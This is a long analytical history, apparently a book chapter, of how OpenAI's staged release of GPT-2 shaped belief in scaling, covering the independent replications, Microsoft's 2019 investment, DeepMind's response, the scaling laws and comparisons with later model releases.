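The statement about existing techniques allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century, but it rules out any need for new methods. A researcher could reject it and still accept the weak and middle forms of belief in scale. Many apparently did, since 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The complaint about too much focus on scale is partly about who benefits. People who made it also tended to say that private firms had too much influence on the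 field, and this was the strongest link between any two questions from different parts of the survey. Lipton and EFF had also combined their doubts about GPT-2 with objections to the power of company laboratories.

The sample leaned towards American academics who used Twitter. About 58% of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 73% were in academia. About a fifth were researchers at company laboratories, who had the computers to act on a belief in scale. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, and Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2019 survey, had both commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, though there is no sign that this influenced either set of results.

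By 2022 respondents had also seen GPT-3 and several larger models, so their answers cannot show how GPT-2 or its release had affected opinion three years earlier. But if only 17% held something like the strong view even then, few can have held it firmly in 2019. The inflated guesses fit Branwen's remark in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that researchers hostile to scaling felt like a powerless minority because they noticed "any scalers at all". Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what the field believed. Someone who followed that discussion from outside, such as an investor or a student choosing a subject, could easily have thought that about half the field believed in scaling when fewer than one in five did.

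## How withholding the model led others to copy it

Several groups built their own versions of GPT-2 while OpenAI was holding back the full model, and Jack Clark later thought that the staged release was partly responsible. In his 2024 newsletter, he named three systems that he believed it had spurred people to create and publish: OpenGPT-2, by students at Brown University; Grover, by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence; and CTRL, by the software company Salesforce. He suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had just published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

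Copying matters to belief in scale because people have to learn how to train a large model to copy it, but not to download it. But an open release would also have reduced copying simply because few people rebuild a program they can get for free. The copiers' own accounts of why they did it help to separate the two explanations.

### Two attempts to publish what OpenAI withheld

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he set out to reproduce the full model in the spring of 2019. He had never worked with a transformer, or with TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted that June, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 of his own money, mainly on building the dataset and testing the code. Google's programme of free computing for researchers supplied the expensive part, a cluster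 of 512 TPU cores for about a week. Leahy was surprised by how readily Google agreed. Whenever he told the programme's staff he was short of computing power, they usually gave him more.

Leahy disagreed with OpenAI's decision and announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released his code and the largest public version of GPT-2 at the time, a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 345M. Clark, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu then talked with him for about an hour. Leahy found them open and respectful but still meant to publish. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy came to think that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the precedent it might help set for letting researchers delay a release over safety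 concerns without ridicule. He withdrew his plan within a week of announcing it.

His copy was also poor. With OpenAI's help, Leahy remeasured its perplexity and reported scores of 43.79 on WikiText-2 and 109.47 on LAMBADA in *Addendum*. OpenAI's smallest model, about a twelfth of the size, did better, with 29.41 and 35.13. Keeping the copy private therefore did little to protect the public, though Leahy thought someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

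In August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Days later two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the value of the computing at about $50,000, and Google again provided it free. The group released the weights, a web page where anyone could generate text, and OpenWebText, their reconstruction of OpenAI's dataset.

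The post gives practical reasons for copying GPT-2, although its subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", sounds much like a wish to prove OpenAI wrong. OpenAI had not released its largest model, so the students wanted to supply one for others to build on. They also considered such models the best tools for countering machine-written text, and saw little point in withholding theirs when other people could copy GPT-2 just as easily. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's makers with questions about the details, without success.

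Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. OpenAI had said only that it hoped to limit the number of copies at first. The strategy did keep a full-size copy out of public hands for six months, longer than several critics had expected.

### Grover and the fear of misuse

Researchers who took OpenAI's warning seriously built Grover to study the threat. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a model with GPT-2's architecture that writes complete news articles. A user can specify the headline, date, author and the website whose style the article should imitate, and Grover fills in whatever is missing. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Training it on 120 gigabytes of news took two weeks and cost $25,000, in addition to the $10,000 spent on collecting the data.

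The researchers used Grover to rewrite articles from propaganda websites and asked people to rate the results. The average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. They then trained the model to recognise machine-written news. It identified its own articles 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models. They concluded that publishing strong generators was essential for defence.

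In a footnote, the Grover paper credits OpenAI's staged release, among other work, with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. The timing is consistent with this, since Grover's training data ran through March 2019 and its final training must have begun after OpenAI's announcement. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, also wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired the way his team shared the model. The team published the smaller versions in June and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it.

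Zellers shared the complaint that journalists had got better early access to GPT-2 than researchers had. A researcher could want to build a substitute for that reason without wanting to embarrass OpenAI.

His argument about defence looked weaker by November. Solaiman and colleagues found that they could build a better detector of GPT-2's text from RoBERTa, a Facebook model that does not generate text, than from a GPT-2 model of similar capacity. Defenders needed examples of the large model's output, which OpenAI had published in May, but they needed the model itself less than Zellers and Cohen had supposed.

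The warning that gave one team a reason to build a full-size model also led some companies to publish less. In May, Hugging Face, which makes tools for working with language models, released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 and discussed the ethics of doing so, but kept its large model private. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345M version of its own text generator that summer. OpenAI cited Hugging Face and Grover as evidence that others were adopting staged release.

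### CTRL

Salesforce's model fits Clark's explanation least well. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) set out to give users more control over what language models write. They put a label, or control code, at the start of every training text to show where it came from. The model learned which kind of writing goes with each label, so a user can choose a style by choosing a code. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with a weeping spider when given the horror code and a four-star product review when given the reviews code.

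This needed a new model. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, a vocabulary about five times the size of GPT-2's and 140 gigabytes of training text, some of it in German, Spanish and French. Free access to GPT-2's weights would not have saved Salesforce much of the work of building it. The company's researchers had also been working since at least 2018 on single systems that handle many language tasks, and they presented CTRL partly as a continuation of that research. They would probably have built something like it whatever OpenAI did.

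The argument over GPT-2 shaped how Keskar and colleagues released their own language model. They published every trained version in September because they considered openness and replicability central to science. They cited historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums work badly for technologies with many uses, and said they were taking a different course. Before the release, experts at the Partnership on AI reviewed the plan and the team considered how the model might be abused. The model came with a code of conduct that had no legal force. Richard Socher, a co-author, had played down the fake-news worry in February.

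The dollar figures for these projects depend on the price of computing time, so core-hours are a better comparison. Grover and CTRL each used 256 TPU cores for two weeks, and Leahy used 512 for about one week. Each run therefore took roughly 86,000 core-hours, which would cost about $26,000 at the $0.30 per core-hour that Zellers and colleagues used.

| Project | 2019 | Largest model | Cost of computing | Release | Main reason for building it |
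|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | May | 1.5 billion | $25,000, plus $10,000 for data | Smaller versions public, largest on application | To study and detect machine-written fake news |
| Hugging Face | May | Not public | Not public | Demonstration only, large model withheld | To build a chatbot |
| Leahy | June | 1.5 billion | About $26,000 at Grover's price, nearly all donated | Code and smaller models | To reproduce GPT-2 and publish it |
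| OpenGPT-2 | August | 1.5 billion | About $50,000, donated | Weights and dataset | To supply the model OpenAI withheld |
| CTRL | September | 1.63 billion | About $26,000 at Grover's price | All versions | To give users control over the text |

### Was Clark right?

Of Clark's three examples, only OpenGPT-2 clearly depended on OpenAI withholding the model. Leahy's project, which Clark did not mention, probably did too, at least in its plan for a public release. Leahy enjoyed this kind of work and might have tried to train a large model anyway, but if the original had been freely available, he would have had nothing to announce for 1 July.

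Grover's case is less clear. If OpenAI had given no warning, Zellers and his colleagues might have chosen another subject. If it had given a warning but released the weights, they could have trained GPT-2 further on news articles, which would have cost less than training a model from scratch. Either way, an open release of the kind Clark imagined would have made a new full-size model less likely. CTRL would probably have appeared anyway, though its release might have been more cautious if OpenAI's critics had not made openness such a prominent issue.

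So Clark's conclusion is better supported than his explanation. An open release would probably have meant one or two fewer full-size models in 2019, perhaps three. But the copiers mostly wrote about wanting a model to use, extend or defend against. There was some defiance at Brown, whose press office later called the project a "small act of rebellion", but the students also wanted a model they could not download.

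The private copies support the same conclusion. OpenAI said its conversations with the groups that had replicated GPT-2 were difficult because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems. A company that keeps its copy secret can't be trying to win a public argument. It may have wanted a large model for its own products, or practice in training one. OpenAI did not name the groups, so some of them may also be in the table. Outsiders can't tell how many would have been satisfied with downloading GPT-2 instead of training their own copy.

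Clark was well placed to judge because he had spoken with at least one of the copiers while they were deciding what to do. But in 2024 he was also arguing against heavy restrictions on AI, and a story in which caution backfires helped his argument. He offered it as a suspicion, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

People also kept retraining GPT-2 after November 2019, when the weights of all four models were public. *Part 1* (2020), a blogger's guide to training language models, describes one such effort. The blogger used free computing time on Google's machines to retrain the smallest model, and got within a few points of OpenAI's perplexity after about an eighth as many training steps. The blogger wanted to develop a more efficient design, and GPT-2 was a convenient baseline.

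### What copying taught

Working from the published paper, Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. They described the work as that of two students with no experience of language modelling, though two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were co-authors and could advise them. Their success is good evidence that OpenAI had described its method truthfully and that GPT-2 did not depend on a secret technique. A known design, a large amount of web text and enough computing power were sufficient.

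Leahy's model, however, was worse than the smallest GPT-2, even though he used the right number of parameters, a similar dataset and, by his own account, a more powerful machine than OpenAI's. Someone who looked only at his model could have concluded that making a network larger achieves nothing. *Addendum* attributes the gap to his training setup. OpenAI had not published its training code, so Leahy had to guess how quickly to adjust the parameters at each stage and how to join separate texts. He also replaced the standard procedure for making the adjustments with one that needs less memory, because the model would not otherwise fit on the TPUs.

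The Brown students avoided this trouble largely because Grover's code was available by the time they wrote their post, and they adapted it, keeping most of its settings. The details Leahy lacked were ordinary engineering knowledge that others could learn from one published example. GPT-2's abilities came mostly from its size and data, though someone had to know how to run the training.

On news articles, Grover's two smaller versions had perplexities more than 5 points lower than GPT-2 models of the same size, presumably because Grover was trained only on news. Larger Grover models had lower perplexity. Size also mattered when one version tried to detect articles written by another. The 355M version detected the largest model's articles 79.5% of the time, while the largest detected the 355M version's 98.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

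Having trained Grover, Zellers concluded that it and GPT-2 were too weak to do much damage. He wrote in The Gradient that the "true danger" lay in "even bigger models", which a serious adversary could afford. This is the weak form of belief in scale, and his argument about misuse brought it to a wide technical readership. His article is one of the clearer cases in which the warning helped to spread the idea that larger models would be more capable.

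OpenWebText, a student reconstruction of the dataset that OpenAI had declined to publish, spread further than any of the copied models. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with downloads peaking at about 1.2 million in February. Facebook had used it to train RoBERTa. OpenAI then built its November 2019 detector on RoBERTa, so the detector relied in part on OpenWebText.

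Gokaslan told Brown University that OpenWebText became a standard because OpenAI never released its dataset or training code. Publishing the weights in February would still have left researchers without either. Much of the demand for the students' data therefore came from OpenAI's decision to withhold its data and code, which was separate from its decision to delay the weights. OpenAI did not reverse that decision in November, and other laboratories often withhold the same things without citing danger.

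### The cost of a copy since 2019

In 2019 the main obstacle to copying GPT-2 was getting $25,000 to $50,000 worth of computing time, and Google removed that obstacle for both Leahy and the Brown students. The price has since fallen sharply from the roughly $43,000 that OpenAI's original run cost. Clark estimated in 2024 that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $250. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who maintains a small open-source training program called nanochat, reported doing it for about $73, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The run took three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the resulting model beat the full GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. By early March, contributors to nanochat had cut the time to two hours, or just under $50 at the same hourly rate.

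These newer models match GPT-2's scores but are not replicas, because they use better data and methods that nobody had in 2019. Some of the lowest cost figures are also for a much smaller model. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described another of Karpathy's programs, but the $20 paid for training only the smallest of the four GPT-2 models.

Work on that smallest model shows how much of the saving comes from better methods. METR (2026) analysed a public contest to train a network to a fixed level of prediction as fast as possible, with the design of GPT-2's 124M version as the starting point. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, all on the same type of machine. METR cautions that methods that work at this size may not work on models hundreds of times larger.

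Karpathy's figure of $73 implies that the cost of training GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. At that rate it would have roughly halved during the nine months that OpenAI withheld the full model, too little to explain why copies appeared when they did. Clark took the longer trend to mean that "you cannot control a technology" whose price drops more than a hundredfold in five years. That is a strong objection to keeping a model secret indefinitely, but OpenAI had asked only for a delay. The delay was cut short because a few people wanted the model enough to build it, and they had a published method and free computing time.

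## How the model won over the people who paid for larger ones

A small team could copy GPT-2 for tens of thousands of dollars. A model a hundred times larger needed a supercomputer, and only a handful of people could approve the money for one. Their views on scaling mattered more than newspaper readers' views, and OpenAI could talk to them in private. *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of the company, gives the fullest account of how it did so, based partly on interviews with current and former employees. Court records confirm some parts of the book and contradict others.

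### The doubters inside OpenAI

OpenAI had to persuade its own staff first. In Hao's account, GPT-2 brought together two lines of work. Alec Radford wanted to take next-word prediction further. Dario Amodei oversaw safety research, and one of his teams had developed a way to train AI by having people compare two attempts at a task, so that the program learns to produce the kind they prefer. The team first used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Amodei wanted to apply it to human values next, but people mostly discuss those in words, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with," he told Hao in 2019.

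So Radford collected a larger dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. Amodei gave this explanation before GPT-3 existed, which makes it more credible than most recollections of the period. Some of the people at OpenAI who worried most about AI were among the first to want a larger language model.

Many of their colleagues had doubted that language alone could lead to general AI. Hao writes that GPT-2 made them reconsider, because better next-word prediction had also improved its performance on tasks that seemed only loosely related. Robotics, the main alternative, looked slow and expensive by comparison, since OpenAI's robotics team kept having hardware problems with its mechanical hand. Amodei came to think that scaling up language models might be the fastest path to AGI, though probably not enough on its own, a view close to the strong form of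 belief in scale.

Withholding the full model from the public cannot have changed what OpenAI's staff learned from it, since they could use it whenever they liked, but it may have affected what they were willing to do next. OpenAI had just warned that GPT-2 could be misused, and a larger model would presumably be more dangerous. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible anyway, but not release the results immediately. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed. A lead over other laboratories was meant to give OpenAI time to make its models safe.

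Under that plan, building a model and releasing it were separate decisions, as OpenAI had just made them with GPT-2. Amodei could have made the same argument after a full open release, but without a recent example to point to. The staged release may therefore have made it easier for cautious people to support scaling, though Hao does not report anyone saying so. If the release had this effect, it would have made them more willing to act on a belief in scale that they had already formed from the model.

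### Microsoft's change of mind

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down before. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, and they show how unimpressed Microsoft's executives had been. The record is partial, because Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case. In August 2017 one executive called the computing cost of OpenAI's next big project, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, a "non-starter". Around the start of 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", or graphics processors. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

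In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about 23,000 times what the computing for GPT-2 had cost.

Hao partly credits a demonstration for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. By her account, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Scott already favoured investing, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. Dota 2 and robotics didn't excite him. He wanted a program that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and help with research. GPT-2 was nowhere near that, but it could summarise and answer questions to a limited extent. Some OpenAI researchers thought a larger model, trained on more data and on tasks closer to the ones Gates cared about, might at least make him neutral. In April 2019 a few of them flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2. Hao writes that this swayed Gates "just enough for the deal to go through".

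Nadella remembers Gates as a sceptic. He testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest, while Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". In an interview quoted in Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment*, Nadella recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". Scott was still writing to Gates about OpenAI in June, two months after the demonstration.

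In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao went further than in her book, saying that Gates, once impressed, helped convince Nadella to approve "these massive investments". That could be true of the later, much larger investments. For 2019, Nadella is the better witness, since he made the decision and was testifying under oath. The two accounts are consistent if the demonstration turned Gates from an opponent into a doubter who didn't block the deal, and Hao claims little more than that in her book.

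Nadella also testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its research on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. He said this after ChatGPT came out, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Scott had written something similar at the time, in a 12 June 2019 email to Nadella and Gates titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which became public as a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

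Scott admitted in the email that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed at playing games. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy of the larger BERT, which has 340 million parameters. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott credited models like BERT with a rise of ten percentage points in one measure of how well Google Search answered questions. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

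Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, says this exchange kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. That overstates its role, because the two companies had announced a cloud computing partnership in 2016 and Microsoft had known about OpenAI's commercial plans since March 2018. The email is more useful as a record of what Scott, one of the decision-makers, believed. He thought that larger models were better and that Microsoft was losing because it could not train them, which is the weak form of belief in scale with a commercial motive.

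Scott seems to have learned this mostly from BERT, whose weights Google had published in late 2018. Microsoft's engineers could have downloaded the model, but he was alarmed by how long they took to train one themselves. The visible parts of his email do not mention GPT-2 or OpenAI's warning about it, though most of the email is still blacked out and may well discuss GPT-2.

Scott and Hood gave Microsoft's board similar reasons that month, according to GeekWire's report of Scott's trial testimony. They said Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure, and that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, also needed a customer whose demands would show engineers what to build next.

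That last reason made the investment attractive even to someone with doubts about scaling. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the billion dollars might return to Microsoft as purchases of cloud computing. Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped return on the investment. But Nadella called the deal a "one-way door" at the trial, as GeekWire reported, because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He would hardly have accepted that just to get a good Azure customer, so he probably believed in OpenAI's research.

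### OpenAI's standing with investors and recruits

The publicity over GPT-2 could still have helped by making OpenAI look more important, since Microsoft did care about reputation. But Scott had already written in early 2018, a year before GPT-2, that OpenAI was "building credibility in the AI community very fast" and that he would like its goodwill, though he doubted that this alone was worth what OpenAI was asking. Scott also testified that over dinner later in 2018 he learned that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Hoffman had therefore decided to invest before GPT-2 was announced, and his involvement answered one of Scott's worries about the company.

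Withholding GPT-2 might also have reassured Microsoft that OpenAI would have something to sell. Microsoft was paying for a commercial licence as well as exclusive cloud rights, and OpenAI would have little to license if it gave away its best models. But Scott had already wondered in his March 2018 email whether the donors realised that OpenAI might build a "closed, for profit thing" on the work they had funded. He can have learned little new from GPT-2, and OpenAI published the full model four months after the deal anyway. Gizmodo notes that Hood was raising concerns about the deal's terms while the full GPT-2 was still unreleased. In the emails that have become public, nobody at Microsoft connects the two.

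The delay also did not apply to OpenAI's potential funders. In April, OpenAI showed Gates a stronger model than the one it was keeping from the public. Its researchers had enlarged the model for the demonstration, so they could have given it even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February.

Withholding the full model probably hurt OpenAI's reputation among researchers at first. Clark later called the approach "extremely unpopular" and recalled that some people saw OpenAI's staff as clueless youngsters making claims about a world they did not understand. A former DeepMind researcher wrote in the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that people commonly viewed OpenAI in 2019 as "a company without clear focus", which suggests that GPT-2's release had not established it as a leader in its rivals' eyes. The decision may have had the opposite effect on a smaller group, people worried about the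 risks of AI who wanted to work at a laboratory willing to hold back its own model. However, none of these accounts names a recruit who joined for that reason, and one of OpenAI's safety researchers left that autumn.

### A memo for DeepMind

In October 2019 Geoffrey Irving, a former research lead in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Hao reports that Irving soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It made the case for scaling up large language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from language alone.

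Hao is the only source for the memo, but Irving's later work is consistent with it. Filan (2022) introduced him as the leader of DeepMind's scalable alignment team and interviewed him about three projects on language models in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, in *Language modelling at scale*. By then GPT-3 had been public for a year and a half, so Gopher is weak evidence that the memo changed anyone's mind.

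Hao's own account suggests that it did not change enough of them. She writes that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, so Irving's arguments had circulated for months without having that effect. The former DeepMind researcher considers it clear that the laboratory had the technical ability and resources to build such models. Its leaders apparently needed to see a much larger model work before they would pay for one.

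OpenAI's release policy did not affect this. Irving had learned about GPT-2 while working at OpenAI, and he took that knowledge with him when he moved to a competitor, DeepMind. Withholding the weights could not prevent that, and publishing them would not have made his case much stronger, because people at DeepMind could already read the paper and its scores.

### The scaling laws

In early 2019 the case for scale rested on a rough trend across GPT-2's four sizes. OpenAI's researchers then measured that trend much more carefully. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of models on an extended version of GPT-2's dataset and changed several things about them:

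- the number of parameters, from 768 to 1.5 billion
- the amount of training text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens
- the shape of the network, meaning its depth, its width and the number of attention units in each layer
- the length of the passages that the model reads
- the amount of text that it processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next

The largest of these models was about the size of the full GPT-2 and had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest. The trend therefore covered a much wider range of sizes than OpenAI's four published models, the largest of which had thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

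Kaplan and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so the two fall together. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or computing power, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. For model size, the curve is:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N꜀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and the researchers chose the constants α and N꜀ to fit their results. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%. N꜀ is the size at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1. Its value depends on how the program splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that it has no fundamental meaning.

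N excludes the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens in a passage, because the trend was much cleaner without them. For a transformer with the usual proportions, N is about 12 × layers × width². The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, so N is about 85 million of its 124 million parameters. The full GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so N is about 1.47 billion. Dividing 8.8 × 10¹³ by 1.47 billion gives roughly 60,000, and 60,000 to the power 0.076 is 2.31.

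| Model | All parameters | Parameters the formula counts | Predicted loss | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 85 million | 2.87 | 17.6 |
| Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1.47 billion | 2.31 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 174 billion | 1.61 | 5.0 |

Putting all 124 million parameters of the smallest model into the formula would give 2.78, which is too low. Wrongly counting the vocabulary's parameters hardly matters for GPT-3, where they make up less than 1% of the total.

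The predictions are for text like the training data, and they assume that the model has plenty of training text and trains until it has almost stopped improving. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text and stopped well before that point, so 1.61 is not GPT-3's actual score. The figure is also an extrapolation to a model 118 times larger than any in the study. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range, but they pointed out that it must flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

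Still, anyone who read the paper in January 2020 could have calculated the last row before OpenAI announced GPT-3. An equation now supported the middle form of belief in scale, that the gains from size are predictable. But the equation predicts only the loss. A reader could calculate that a model with 174 billion parameters would be about half as uncertain about the next token as GPT-2, but not whether it could translate, do arithmetic or write a usable program. The main reason to expect new abilities was that GPT-2 had gained some as its loss fell.

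Other results in the paper strengthened the case for size over clever design. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. As models trained only on web pages got better at predicting web pages, their predictions of books and Wikipedia improved in step. Design did matter when the paper compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs did as well as transformers near the start of a passage but worse later on.

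Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computing power between model size and training text. For every tenfold increase in computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. In 2020, a laboratory with a new supercomputer would have built an enormous model if it followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice in 2022, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts, and laboratories have since put much more of their computing power into training on additional text.

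Hao writes that Microsoft was preparing a machine for OpenAI with ten thousand of Nvidia's V100 chips, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to use all of them to train GPT-3. Many of OpenAI's researchers, including some of those closest to the evidence for scaling, doubted that this would work, and some argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and more predictable. Amodei won because other leaders supported him for their own reasons. Only Sutskever's reason was scientific, as he wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling transformers. Greg Brockman wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

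OpenAI published the scaling laws in full, eleven months after it had declined to publish GPT-2. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly because the dataset stayed private, but they could run similar ones on their own text. The formula was what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. It probably mattered more than GPT-2's weights to a competitor deciding how much to spend, because it applied to models nobody had built yet.

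### Did the scaling work speed up AI?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's founders uses Hao's reporting to argue that Amodei and his colleagues sped up AI development while believing they were making AI safer. The founders included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who all worked on the scaling laws. The author describes the post as a countercase rather than a balanced analysis.

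The author argues that no other company was prepared to train transformers on text at such a scale. If OpenAI had not enlarged GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, and without Microsoft's computers OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3. Every paper, demonstration and code release alerted competitors. The author finds the publication of the scaling laws especially hard to defend, because people who wanted more time for safety research were telling their rivals how to go faster. The author guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

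The Microsoft step is the most doubtful. Nadella and Scott's reasons suggest they would have wanted a deal even without the Gates demonstration, though perhaps not with a laboratory that had no strong language model. The post's author hardly blames the staged release, and mentions the nine-month delay mainly as a precaution that failed because Connor Leahy could train his own version from OpenAI's published descriptions.

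Amodei's team answered this criticism by saying that somebody else would soon have done the same work. They were clearly right about models the size of GPT-2, which others quickly copied. Scott's email shows that Microsoft was already trying to catch up with Google in scale, and Gates wanted it to do so without OpenAI.

The answer is much less convincing for GPT-3. Microsoft's executives had told their board that they were not ready to run such a programme themselves. DeepMind had the resources and Irving's memo but waited. Hao reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, even after GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without a clear idea of what the technology would look like and what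 it would be good for. Organisations that hesitated after seeing GPT-3 would probably have waited longer without it.

Falling costs would have limited the delay. The cost of matching GPT-2 has dropped by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If larger models became cheaper at the same rate, a laboratory could afford a project that was ten times over its budget after about two and a half years. But some of that drop came from the AI boom that OpenAI helped to start, so costs might have fallen more slowly without OpenAI. A delay of one to three years is a reasonable guess, though nobody can test it.

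Some people at OpenAI also argued that delay would be dangerous. If chips keep improving while nobody trains very large models on them, whoever finally tries can scale up very quickly, and everyone else has less time to adapt. They called this a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, who did safety research at OpenAI, later wrote that the effect seemed real in hindsight. The forum post replies that large models also increase demand for chips, so Nvidia makes more of them and more are available for the next jump. If that is right, scaling early both uses up some of the overhang and adds to it, and the case for having built GPT-3 in 2020 depends on which effect was larger.

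## How other model releases compare

Nobody can test how people would have reacted to GPT-2 in February 2019 without OpenAI's warning, but companies have released other language models with and without warnings. If the warning did much to spread belief in scale, similar models released without one should have attracted less attention and money. Within a year of GPT-2, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each announced a larger model without a warning. OpenAI then let outsiders use GPT-3 and ChatGPT through its own servers. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it.

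The last two columns are rough judgements, and every case differs from GPT-2 in several ways at once.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Manner of release | Press attention | Effect on other laboratories' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Public warning, then weights in four stages | General press worldwide | A few copies at $25,000 to $50,000 each |
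| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Paper and code, no warning | Mostly technical | Microsoft used the code for Turing-NLG |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | Paper, code and weights, no warning | Mostly technical | No clear effect |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | Private demonstration, no warning | Trade press | No clear effect |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020, access from June | 175 billion | Paper, then access for approved users | Hundreds of outlets | DeepMind spent more, but most executives elsewhere held back |
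| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | Not public | Free to anyone | General press worldwide | Google, Meta and Chinese companies made large models a priority |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Not public | Public warning, access for about 50 organisations | General press worldwide | Hard to detect, since rivals already spent heavily |

### Larger models with no warning

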